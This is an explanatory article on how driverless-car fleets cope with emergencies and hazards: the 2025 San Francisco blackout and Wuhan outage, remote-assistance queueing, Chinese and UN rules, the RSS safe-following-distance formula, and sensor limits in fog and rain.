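Waymo at first kept the number of stops confidential, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, but released it three weeks later. Some later accounts confused stops with cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), for example, referred to more than 1,500 robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area. Waymo's total also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It doesn't show where each car stood or for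 how long, which is the information that matters most to an ambulance crew.

The city's records fill part of that gap. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its way. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another Waymo to let more crews through. The agency admits it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and it thinks busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

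Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers knew which cars were blocking fire engines, but they could not tell the people who might have moved those cars first.

Experts initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo later attributed the delays to the number of requests. Smith, a legal scholar, had suggested a similar cause as one possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He has seen driverless-car companies sort and assign requests badly, which can make delays grow faster than a shortage of staff alone would. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering one car's question would not get it moving if another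 Waymo was in front of it.

### A queue in numbers

Waymo keeps secret how often its cars request help, so any calculation has to assume a rate. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

Suppose a blackout affects 1,000 cars. Each car sends a new request five minutes after its last answer, each answer takes an agent one minute, and all 70 agents deal only with these cars. Together they give 70 answers a minute, so each car gets an answer about every 14.3 minutes (1,000/70). It drives for five of those minutes and is stuck for the other 9.3.

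In general, if N cars share c agents, each answer takes s minutes, and a car drives for Z minutes between an answer and its next request, the time stuck per request is

W = N·s/c − Z

At any moment, 350 cars are driving (70 answers a minute times five minutes) and 650 are stuck.

The formula applies only when every agent is busy, which under these assumptions happens at about 420 cars. With fewer cars, there is hardly any waiting. Above 420, each additional car adds one to the number stuck, because the agents can keep only 350 moving. A remote centre can therefore work smoothly for months and then jam during a somewhat larger outage.

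| Change to the example | Time stuck per request | Cars stuck at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.3 min | 650 |
| 140 agents instead of 70 | 2.1 min | 300 |
| Answers take 30 seconds | 2.1 min | 300 |
| Cars drive 10 minutes between requests | 4.3 min | 300 |
| Cars drive 15 minutes between requests | Just over 1 min | Just over 60 |

The example is much worse than what happened in San Francisco. Agents in the example would release 4,200 cars an hour, most after a wait of several minutes. Waymo logged 1,593 long stops in 11 hours, so the real surge must have been smaller or much shorter. But the real agents also had to serve Waymo's other cities.

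### Asking fewer questions

Waymo's main remedy was to make the cars send fewer requests. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context when they meet a dark traffic signal. An alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can react sooner.

Context, such as knowing about a blackout, can let a car ask fewer questions without being less cautious. As an invented example, suppose that on a normal day one signal in 1,000 is dark, and the software mistakes one working signal in 1,000 for a dark one. When it detects a dark signal, it is right only about half the time, so it makes sense for the car to ask. In a blackout that has put out 90% of the signals, the same detection is right more than 99.9% of the time, so a car that knows about the blackout has less need to ask.

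However, information that a signal is dead doesn't show whether the driver on the left will yield. Waymo also wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was now "refining them to match our current scale". This suggests that Waymo may drop some checks because it has too many cars for them, as well as because the cars have more information.

With this change, one person can mark a whole region instead of answering hundreds of separate requests from cars at individual junctions. Only this kind of oversight can keep up with a growing fleet. But nobody checks each junction any more, and a mistake in the marking affects every car in the region.

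Whether this is a real loss depends on how useful the checks were. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them drive without the human check (*Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, San Francisco Chronicle, reprinted in Mass Transit, 2026). The 7,000 crossings lend his argument some support, but Waymo has not said how many of them followed a human answer. It would also help to know how often staff told a car not to go, because if they almost never did, the checks mostly added delay.

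Smith also objects that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it waits for help in an active lane where a human driver would not pause, because a Level 4 system is supposed to handle such situations by itself.

### Telling a whole fleet to stop

A company can also take all its cars off the road. In San Francisco, Waymo stopped taking bookings, directed its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in waves. This takes time because a car in a traffic jam cannot reach the kerb and a depot can only take in so many cars at once. The command also has to travel over the same wireless links as everything else.

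The Chronicle obtained the text messages that Mayor Daniel Lurie exchanged with Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 4 p.m. the company was still telling reporters that it was operating. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie wrote that a Waymo was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, and about ten minutes later the company suspended its service. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana told him that all the locations he had reported were clear and had been before 7 p.m., and she apologised that her teams had not informed him.

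The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Some callers may have been describing cars that had been there for a while, but dispatchers were still calling the hotline until about 8 p.m. The fleet-wide stop clearly took effect well after it was announced.

Pausing a service works better before the trouble starts. On 18 November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars had caused jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). On 22 November Mayor Lurie announced that the company had agreed to pause again from the next day, ahead of another storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Forecasters had predicted heavy rain and very high tides, so the company had time to bring its cars in, but an earthquake would give no such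 notice. A pause also removes transport that people may need, and Smith wants emergency plans to consider what happens if many people come to depend on driverless cars.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

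One rider, Lu Guanggu, was in a taxi that stopped on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that his repeated calls to customer service went unanswered while the app showed the trip as active. He could have opened the door, but traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded, and a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours.

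Other riders had mixed results with the emergency button. One said the system cut off his SOS calls and he had to ring customer service more than 20 times, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese technology news item. Another got through within seconds and was told to get out, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), from the minor Chinese outlet FintecDaily.

The police confirmed little about the cause, and most of the explanations in circulation come from elsewhere.

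| Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Cars stopped in the road and could not move, nobody was hurt, and a system failure was the suspected cause | Official police statement |
| At least 100 cars were affected | A traffic officer in a news video |
| There was a "network issue" | An automated message in Lu's car |
| A cloud system failed | Chinese press reports |
| The link between the cars and Baidu's computers probably broke down | Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University |
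| The cars' safety self-checks probably made them stop | An unnamed industry insider |

Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the figure of 100 cars to the officer, not to the official statement. The explanations fit together fairly well, since a fault in the cloud could break the link, and the cars may then have stopped as programmed. But this is a guess, as neither Baidu nor the authorities had published the cause by September.

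If the link did fail, more remote staff would not have helped, because no request could reach them. Where the cars stopped would still have mattered. Zhu said they should ideally have pulled over to the roadside, and Wang mentions videos in which other vehicles had hit some of them from behind. A rule such as "stop in the lane if the connection drops" may be tolerable for one car on a quiet street, but when a whole fleet follows it, a network fault blocks roads all over a city.

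### China's halt to new permits

In late April, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars because of the outage. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new pilot projects or expand to more cities, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. An incident involving Baidu had led to such a pause at least once before, according to the Bloomberg article in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

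The halt lasted about three months. Regulators finished an industry-wide safety review in late June, and some cities then gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg article based on unnamed sources. One of the first new permits went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen.

Baidu's cars had returned to parts of Wuhan by early August. FintecDaily described a cautious restart in outlying districts, away from the busiest streets, and reported that users in one district could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car. The public has not learned from the review what went wrong, so outsiders cannot judge whether Baidu has fixed it. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, a mandatory national standard will at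 least set requirements for when and how a car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre from 1 July 2027.

### Why so many cars fail together

Staffing a remote centre is easy if cars get into trouble independently. If 1,000 cars each need help 2% of the time, about 20 need it at any moment, and the number almost never rises above 40. This estimate doesn't hold when the problems have a shared cause, because many cars then need help at the same time.

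A power outage can affect both driverless cars and the systems used to help them. The San Francisco outage darkened traffic signals and also hit Waymo's own facilities, so the company began recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. Axios reported that the outage disrupted mobile networks too. It could therefore have increased the number of requests for help and made them harder to answer.

Many cars may also depend on the same mobile network. Smith asked whether Waymo's cars can switch between several networks or use something other than mobile service. A second network is a real backup only if its masts don't depend on the same electricity supply as the first.

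Software is perhaps the most important reason many cars need help at once, because every car in a fleet may run the same version. The faulty Waymo release in autumn 2025 affected more than 3,000 cars, whereas a human driver who misjudges a school bus doesn't cause other drivers to make the same mistake. A company can limit this risk by updating a few cars first, though a rare fault may not show up until the whole fleet has the new version.

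Crowds can have the same effect. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some used up their batteries while idling and then blocked the road for hours. Remote guidance cannot move a car with an empty battery.

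### How many cars per person?

Waymo's figures from February 2026 work out to about 43 cars for each agent on duty. The fleet has since grown to roughly 4,000 cars. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives said the company could provide more remote assistance when demand rose, but they did not say how many staff it had added to handle surges.

China has asked for far more remote staff. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) call for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis, so a fleet of 3,000 would need at least 1,000 officers. The American research centre that translated the trial guidelines had found no final version by October 2025. The Chinese government is now drafting new rules for highly automated driving, and it is unclear whether they will keep the ratio.

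The two ratios apply to different jobs. A Chinese safety officer must be able to take control of the car in an emergency, whereas a Waymo agent answers questions. In the queue example, one agent for every six affected cars would be enough to prevent a backlog, so the Chinese ratio would provide more than enough people. On an ordinary day, though, most of them would have little to do, and people's attention fades in such jobs.

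A fixed ratio also ignores how often the cars need help, which may fall as the software improves. A limit on how long a car may wait for an answer during a surge would better reflect what matters on the street. Companies could meet it with more staff, better software or both.

### Testing a fleet for disasters

After the blackout, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both think fleets above a certain size should face extra permit conditions, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. A size threshold makes sense because a thousand stopped cars can close a city's main roads, while ten are only a nuisance.

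San Francisco's agencies have made the most detailed proposal. They want the state to require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test those plans with the city. The tests would include tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined disaster, and road tests if the city asks for them. The agencies also want data on where cars stopped and for how long. In July, after the fireworks, the mayor asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

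Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules needed to address. It pointed to its improvements and to incident managers on duty around the clock. At the March hearing, it described a new system for dealing with the most urgent problems first, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). These steps are sensible, but Waymo chose them itself and outsiders have not seen them tested.

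A tabletop exercise could show that a dispatcher has no quick way to reach Waymo, one of the main failures in December, but not how long the queue of cars would get. To find that out, a company could send its remote centre simulated requests from a thousand cars at once, cut one of its network connections during the test, and time the answers.

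## How does the car decide how closely to follow?

Remote staff cannot tell thousands of cars how closely to follow the vehicle in front, so engineers or regulators choose a rule and the numbers in it before the cars set out. Each car then applies the rule at every moment of the trip, without anyone having to watch the car.

The simplest rule is a fixed time gap, such as two seconds. It ignores how well either vehicle can brake, so the gap can be longer than necessary on a dry road and far too short on ice. A more careful rule calculates the gap from both vehicles' braking ability.

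### A safe distance from the worst case

The best-known formula of this kind comes from Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which is meant to express the legal duty of reasonable care in mathematics. The model starts from five common-sense rules, the first of which is "Do not hit someone from behind."

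Imagine one car following another in a single lane when the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is still speeding up. It then brakes, but less hard than the front car. The gap was safe if the rear car still stops short of the front one. The calculation uses these quantities:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
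- ρ is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that delay.
- b_min is the weakest braking that the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the front car will apply.

During the response time, the rear car covers v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ. It then needs another (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) to stop. The front car travels v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops. The safe distance d is the difference:

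d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, d is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes and 57.8 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 43 metres.

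The table changes one of these invented values at a time.

| Change to the example | Safe distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 43 m | 2.2 s |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 63 m | 3.1 s |
| No acceleration during the response time | 35 m | 1.8 s |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 24 m | 1.2 s |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 48 m | 2.4 s |
| Front car stops instantly | 68 m | 3.4 s |

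The extra half-second of response time adds almost 20 metres, although a car at 20 m/s covers only 10 metres in that time. The rest comes mostly from the speed the car may gain before it brakes.

### What the proof guarantees

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a car that follows their rule never runs into the vehicle ahead. No collision can happen while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car may carry on for the response time ρ, with acceleration no greater than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula leaves just enough room for this. A stopped car may not set off again until the gap is safe, so the same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe.

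The guarantee fails if the front vehicle brakes harder than b_max or rolls backwards, or if the rear car responds more slowly or brakes more weakly than its makers assumed. It also doesn't cover vehicles that hit the car from the side or from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by traffic on a highway cannot rule out such a crash, and they aim instead for a car that never causes one.

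*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later gave a computer-checked proof that the same-lane rule is safe, using KeYmaera X, a program for verifying systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. The proof carries over to Python code, so a programming mistake is less likely to invalidate the safety guarantee. The guarantee still holds only if the assumptions about brakes are true.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a case where the formula fails. It compares only the places where the two cars stop. If the rear car has much better brakes, its calculated stopping point can be behind the front car's even though the two would collide before stopping. For example, suppose both cars are again travelling at 20 m/s, but the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero, yet the cars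 collide unless they start at least 2.4 metres apart. The original proof is correct because it assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, but an engineer could easily apply the formula where that assumption doesn't hold. Koopman and colleagues published a corrected version.

### Who chooses the numbers?

Most of the numbers in the formula describe the company's own car. Engineers can measure its response time and how hard it can brake, and they can limit its acceleration in software. The exception is b_max, the hardest the vehicle ahead can brake, which the company's car has no way of knowing.

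A high value for b_max, the hardest braking assumed for the car in front, is safer but makes the driverless car drive very timidly. If engineers assumed the car in front could stop instantly, their car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as a stationary obstacle, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set reasonable values, possibly with different ones for wet or icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the choice as a social one, because the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

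IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers have to consider in their safety models for a set of traffic scenarios. These assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) contrasts this with planning for road users who might jump sideways into the road at any moment.

The standard is neutral about technology, so a company can use RSS or another model. Developers still have to find values for the assumptions. IEEE's companion guide, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, describes ways to do this for particular roads and scenarios. Two companies could presumably both comply with IEEE 2846 and follow at different distances. The standard would still be useful because a regulator would know what to ask them, such as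 how hard they expect the vehicle ahead to brake, and why.

### The minimum gaps in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets numerical limits on how closely an automated car may follow the vehicle ahead. It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The system does the driving, but a driver must be able to take over when prompted, so these cars are not driverless.

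Up to 60 km/h, the minimum distance is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap from the table. The last column gives the RSS distance for two cars at the same speed, calculated with the values from the first example.

| Speed | Cars and light vans | Lorries and buses | RSS example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 km/h | 1.0 s (2.0 m) | 1.2 s (2.4 m) | 2.7 m |
| 10 km/h | 1.1 s (3.1 m) | 1.4 s (3.9 m) | 3.6 m |
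| 20 km/h | 1.2 s (6.7 m) | 1.6 s (8.9 m) | 7.4 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 s (10.8 m) | 1.8 s (15.0 m) | 12.3 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s (15.6 m) | 2.0 s (22.2 m) | 18.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s (20.8 m) | 2.2 s (30.6 m) | 24.9 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s (26.7 m) | 2.4 s (40.0 m) | 32.6 m |

The RSS distances for cars are longer than the UN minimums mainly because RSS allows for the following car to be speeding up when the danger appears. Without that allowance, the RSS distance at 60 km/h would be 25.7 metres, a metre less than the UN minimum.

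Above 60 km/h, the regulation has no table of minimum distances, and the system must keep the minimum distance that applies in the country where it is driving. National rules therefore set the minimum gap at the speeds where a short gap is most dangerous.

The table comes from the version in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarizes four later supplements and mentions no change to the table. But the Council of the EU listed the regulation among many that the UN's vehicle forum might modify in June 2026.

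That month the forum also approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes drafts that rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the car is safe, and monitoring once the car is in use. A company that builds driverless cars may therefore have to justify its own rule for following distance, whereas a maker of lane-keeping systems can look up the number.

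### When another vehicle cuts in

Another driver who moves into the lane ahead of the car can suddenly make a safe gap unsafe. Regulation 157 requires the car to restore its distance "at the next available opportunity" without harsh braking, unless it needs an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision. The manufacturer must also limit "string instability", in which each vehicle in a line brakes harder than the one ahead, so a small disturbance grows as it travels back through the traffic.

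Suppose a car is doing 60 km/h with the minimum gap of 26.7 metres, and a van cuts in 12 metres ahead at the same speed. If the car slows by 5 km/h, it needs about 11 seconds to restore the minimum gap. The regulation normally requires the system to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes with full force, except when that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap, so the rule gives the car less protection during those 11 seconds.

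The RSS rule for a single lane is stricter, because it requires a car with an unsafe gap to brake at b_min or harder. If a car followed this rule at every cut-in, it would brake harshly, which the UN regulation is meant to prevent. RSS also forbids reckless cut-ins and holds the driver who cut in responsible. That may help settle who pays for the damage, but it doesn't give the car behind enough room.

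For slower vehicles that cut in, the regulation states how much warning the system can expect. Let v be the difference in speed. The system must avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, the time to collision is more than

v/(2·6) + 0.35 seconds

Multiplying by v gives a distance of 0.35·v + v²/(2·6), which is the ordinary stopping distance for a delay of 0.35 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s². If the other vehicle is 10 m/s (36 km/h) slower, the system must avoid a collision whenever the gap is longer than 11.8 metres, provided it could see the sideways movement for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. For shorter gaps, the regulation allows for the possibility that a collision is unavoidable, but the system may not simply switch itself off.

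An annex to the regulation contains two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver, which authorities can use to judge whether a human would have prevented a crash. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that recorded the daily driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. The researchers reconstructed how each vehicle moved, then replaced the human driver with the models.

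| | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not respond | 4 | 0 |

The competent and careful driver model is deliberately slow to react. It waits until the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, then takes 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The Fuzzy Safety Model reacts in proportion to the threat, but the researchers think it may be oversensitive to small sideways movements.

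The comparison favors the human drivers because the sample included only near-crashes in which they braked and avoided a collision. It still shows that the choice of model matters a great deal. A system that did no better than the slower model would brake later than most of these drivers, but an authority might consider it careful enough. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) raises a related concern, that the regulation uses fixed parameters to describe traffic in its test scenarios without examining the choice of those parameters.

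### Wet roads, worn brakes and misjudged speeds

The safe distance is much longer on a slippery road. If both cars in the first example can brake only half as hard, it rises from 43 to 76 metres. If the front car is on dry asphalt and only the rear car is on the slippery patch, it rises to 101 metres. Koopman and colleagues describe how this can happen even within a single lane, when the front car brakes on a cleared tyre track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

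They calculated safe distances at 25 m/s (90 km/h) for many combinations of brakes and road surfaces. In the selected results below, the front car can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²), a limit most cars are not designed to exceed.

| Weakest braking of the rear car | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 41 m |
| 0.4 g | 70 m |
| 0.3 g | 100 m |
| 0.1 g | 338 m |
| 0.05 g (ice) | 695 m |

With no upper limit on the front car's braking, the last figure rises to 727 metres. No company could run a taxi service whose cars always left that much room, but the proof would not cover a car that left less on an icy day.

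Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating limits into many small sets of conditions, such as "flat, dry road" or "hill with possible ice". Engineers could then prove a safe distance for each. The car would have to detect which set applies and switch in good time, for instance before reaching a bridge in near-freezing weather. They admit that this only moves the uncertainty from the formula to whether the car has recognised the conditions. Intel, which owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed one of its authors, so these doubts about RSS did not come from a rival.

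A more recent proposal, *VLM-CASE* (2026), adjusts the distance continuously. A model assesses the road surface from camera images, and the formula assumes weaker braking when the car has less grip. The formula also adds a margin when visibility is poor. However, if the model mistakes black ice for damp asphalt, the car will follow much too closely.

A car's own brakes can also be weaker than expected because of wear, overheating or a splash from a puddle. Koopman and colleagues suggest that the car could test its brakes now and then during the trip, but they think the method needs more work.

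Errors in measured speed matter less than errors about grip, though they add up. In the first example, the calculated gap is about 2.4 metres too short if the car overestimates the front vehicle's speed by 1 m/s, and about 6 metres too short if it underestimates its own speed by the same amount. Engineers can add a margin for typical errors, but a run of bad measurements can produce an error larger than any margin. Koopman and colleagues doubt that companies could make such runs rare enough for a strict proof, because the car has to act before it can collect many more measurements.

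### Caution and traffic flow

Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and drives at 72 km/h, a lane can carry about 1,500 cars an hour with gaps of 43 metres, fewer than 1,100 with gaps of 63 metres, and almost 2,500 with gaps of 24 metres. The 24-metre gap assumes that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4. Better brakes, or better knowledge of them, can therefore increase capacity as much as a bolder driving style, without the added risk.

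RSS distances are often longer than a car turns out to need. *ScenePilot* (2026) attributes this mainly to the response time, during which the rear car may still be accelerating, and to the low value assumed for its braking. A car 30 metres behind another at 72 km/h breaks the rule in the first example, but it will stop in time if it actually brakes as hard as the car ahead.

Some of the space automated cars leave has no safety benefit. *SEIDM* (2026) examined the Intelligent Driver Model, a common formula for simulating how one car follows another. In the paper's simulations, the following car typically accelerated at less than 0.25 m/s² even when it was more than ten seconds from a collision. The gaps grew larger than necessary, and the road carried less traffic.

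Mobileye's paper *Vision Zero* (2019) presents RSS as a way to eliminate accidents "without Compromising Traffic Throughput", though its guarantee holds only when everyone on the road complies. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) reported a less favourable result at a simulated junction without traffic lights. Cars using an RSS strategy waited about 20 seconds on average even when only 200 cars an hour arrived in each lane. When arrivals rose from 400 to 800 an hour in each lane, hardly any more cars got through. The strategies that did better let the cars communicate and agree on who went first, so part of their advantage came from the communication.

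Study results differ on how traffic is affected by adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance while a human supervises. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) reviews some simulations in which highway capacity barely changed and another in which congestion disappeared once a quarter of the cars had the system. Gaps that are too short can also make traffic worse. When more than 60% of cars had a version that communicates with other cars, capacity near exits fell because drivers who wanted to leave could not find room to change lanes.

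Other drivers are also more likely to cut into a long gap. A car that moves into the middle of a 43-metre gap has about 19 metres in front of it and 19 behind. Falling back by a whole gap and a car's length delays the driverless car's passenger by only 2.4 seconds at 72 km/h. The effect on safety is more serious, because after each cut-in the car spends several seconds with less room than its rule requires. In dense traffic, a longer minimum gap may therefore give less protection than the formula implies.

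### Distance rules around learned driving

In a learned driving system, a neural network trained on examples of driving outputs the car's path or its control commands. The network may keep a sensible distance without having a following-distance setting that an engineer could read or change. Explicit rules can still limit what the network does, and researchers have tried several ways of adding them.

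*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) puts a set of rules between the network and the car's controls, without retraining the network. The guard looks for obstacles in a corridor around the network's planned path. It calculates an RSS stopping distance for any obstacle there and converts that distance into limits on the throttle and brakes. Radar provides a second check for solid objects the network never learned to recognise, and the more cautious limit applies. If the network is already steering round the obstacle, the guard narrows the corridor so that it doesn't block the manoeuvre. This exception is practical, but it makes the guard depend partly on the plan it is supposed to check.

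*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) analyses another design, in which a complex system drives as long as the car keeps the RSS distance. When the gap becomes too short, a switch hands control to a much simpler controller that does the required braking. The switch hands control back once there is room to spare. Engineers need to prove only that the simple controller and the switch are safe. This makes the design attractive for neural networks, which are very hard to verify.

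Mobileye's fully automated test cars were using RSS by 2019, according to Koopman and colleagues. Most of the recent evidence on learned systems comes from simulation, so it doesn't show how strictly such rules constrain the robotaxis now on the road.

The most recent results suggest that explicit checks still improve learned driving. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) added a layer that revises a network's plans before the car follows them. Over 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97. The rate per kilometre fell more sharply, from 8.2 to 5.6, because the cars also drove further. Both rates are far too high for a real car, so the figures are useful only for comparing the planner with and without the layer.

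On 36 of the routes, the researchers removed a geometric test of whether the planned path was clear of other objects. Collisions rose from 10 to 17, although the cars drove almost the same distance. When the researchers removed the part of the layer that rewards progress, the cars collided less often, even per kilometre, but moved forward much less.

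## How is the car limited in fog, rain and darkness?

A driverless car should go slowly enough to stop within the distance its sensors can cover. Fog, heavy rain and darkness shorten that distance, so the car has to slow down, and in the worst conditions it should not drive at all. A following-distance rule cannot replace this rule, because it applies only to vehicles the car has already detected.

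### What each sensor loses

Driverless cars use up to three main kinds of sensor. Cameras record light, lidar times the echoes of laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves. Fog droplets are roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, which is large enough to scatter visible light and the near-infrared light of a lidar. A car's radar waves are about 4 millimetres long and pass through fog almost unaffected.

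Meteorologists commonly define visibility, V, as the distance over which fog removes 95% of a beam of light. The contrast of a distant object fades at about the same rate, so a camera in daylight receives roughly e^(−3R/V) of the normal contrast from an object at distance R. A lidar pulse travels out and back, so the lidar receives roughly e^(−6R/V) of its usual echo. If visibility is 100 metres and the object is 50 metres away, the camera keeps 22% of the contrast and the lidar gets 5% of its echo. A sensitive lidar may still detect the object from that echo, so these figures don't show which sensor works better. At night, a camera that relies on the car's headlights loses light in the same way as lidar, because the light makes the trip twice.

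| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Weaker echoes, and false ones from droplets | Little effect |
| Heavy rain and spray | Blurred image, drops on the lens | Weaker and false echoes, drops on the cover | Somewhat weaker signal |
| Darkness | Needs headlights or street lighting | Little effect | No effect |
| Low sun | Part of the image may wash out | Some extra noise | No effect |

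Radar gives a coarser picture than cameras or lidar. It may struggle to separate a stationary car from a metal sign beside it, and people reflect radio waves weakly. A car with all three sensors does better in fog than a car with cameras alone, but it still loses much of the detail.

Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar. Waymo (2019) argued that the cars can rely on radar and lidar when fog, dust or heavy rain impairs the cameras. Its newest cars heat their sensors and clean them automatically, according to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025).

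### How a car estimates its range of sight

An empty road and a road hidden by fog can look alike to a driverless car, because in both cases its sensors detect nothing ahead. Software can distinguish them by checking for things that should be there. If the map shows a road sign 80 metres ahead and neither camera nor lidar detects it, the sensors probably can't see that far. Lane markings that disappear at 40 metres also suggest poor visibility, as does a vehicle ahead that vanishes without turning off.

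The software can also compare sensors. If the radar detects something solid at 60 metres and the cameras show a clear road, the cameras may have a problem, or the radar echo may be false. A car with only cameras has fewer such checks. It can compare overlapping views, or use a neural network trained to recognise fog, glare and dirt in the images.

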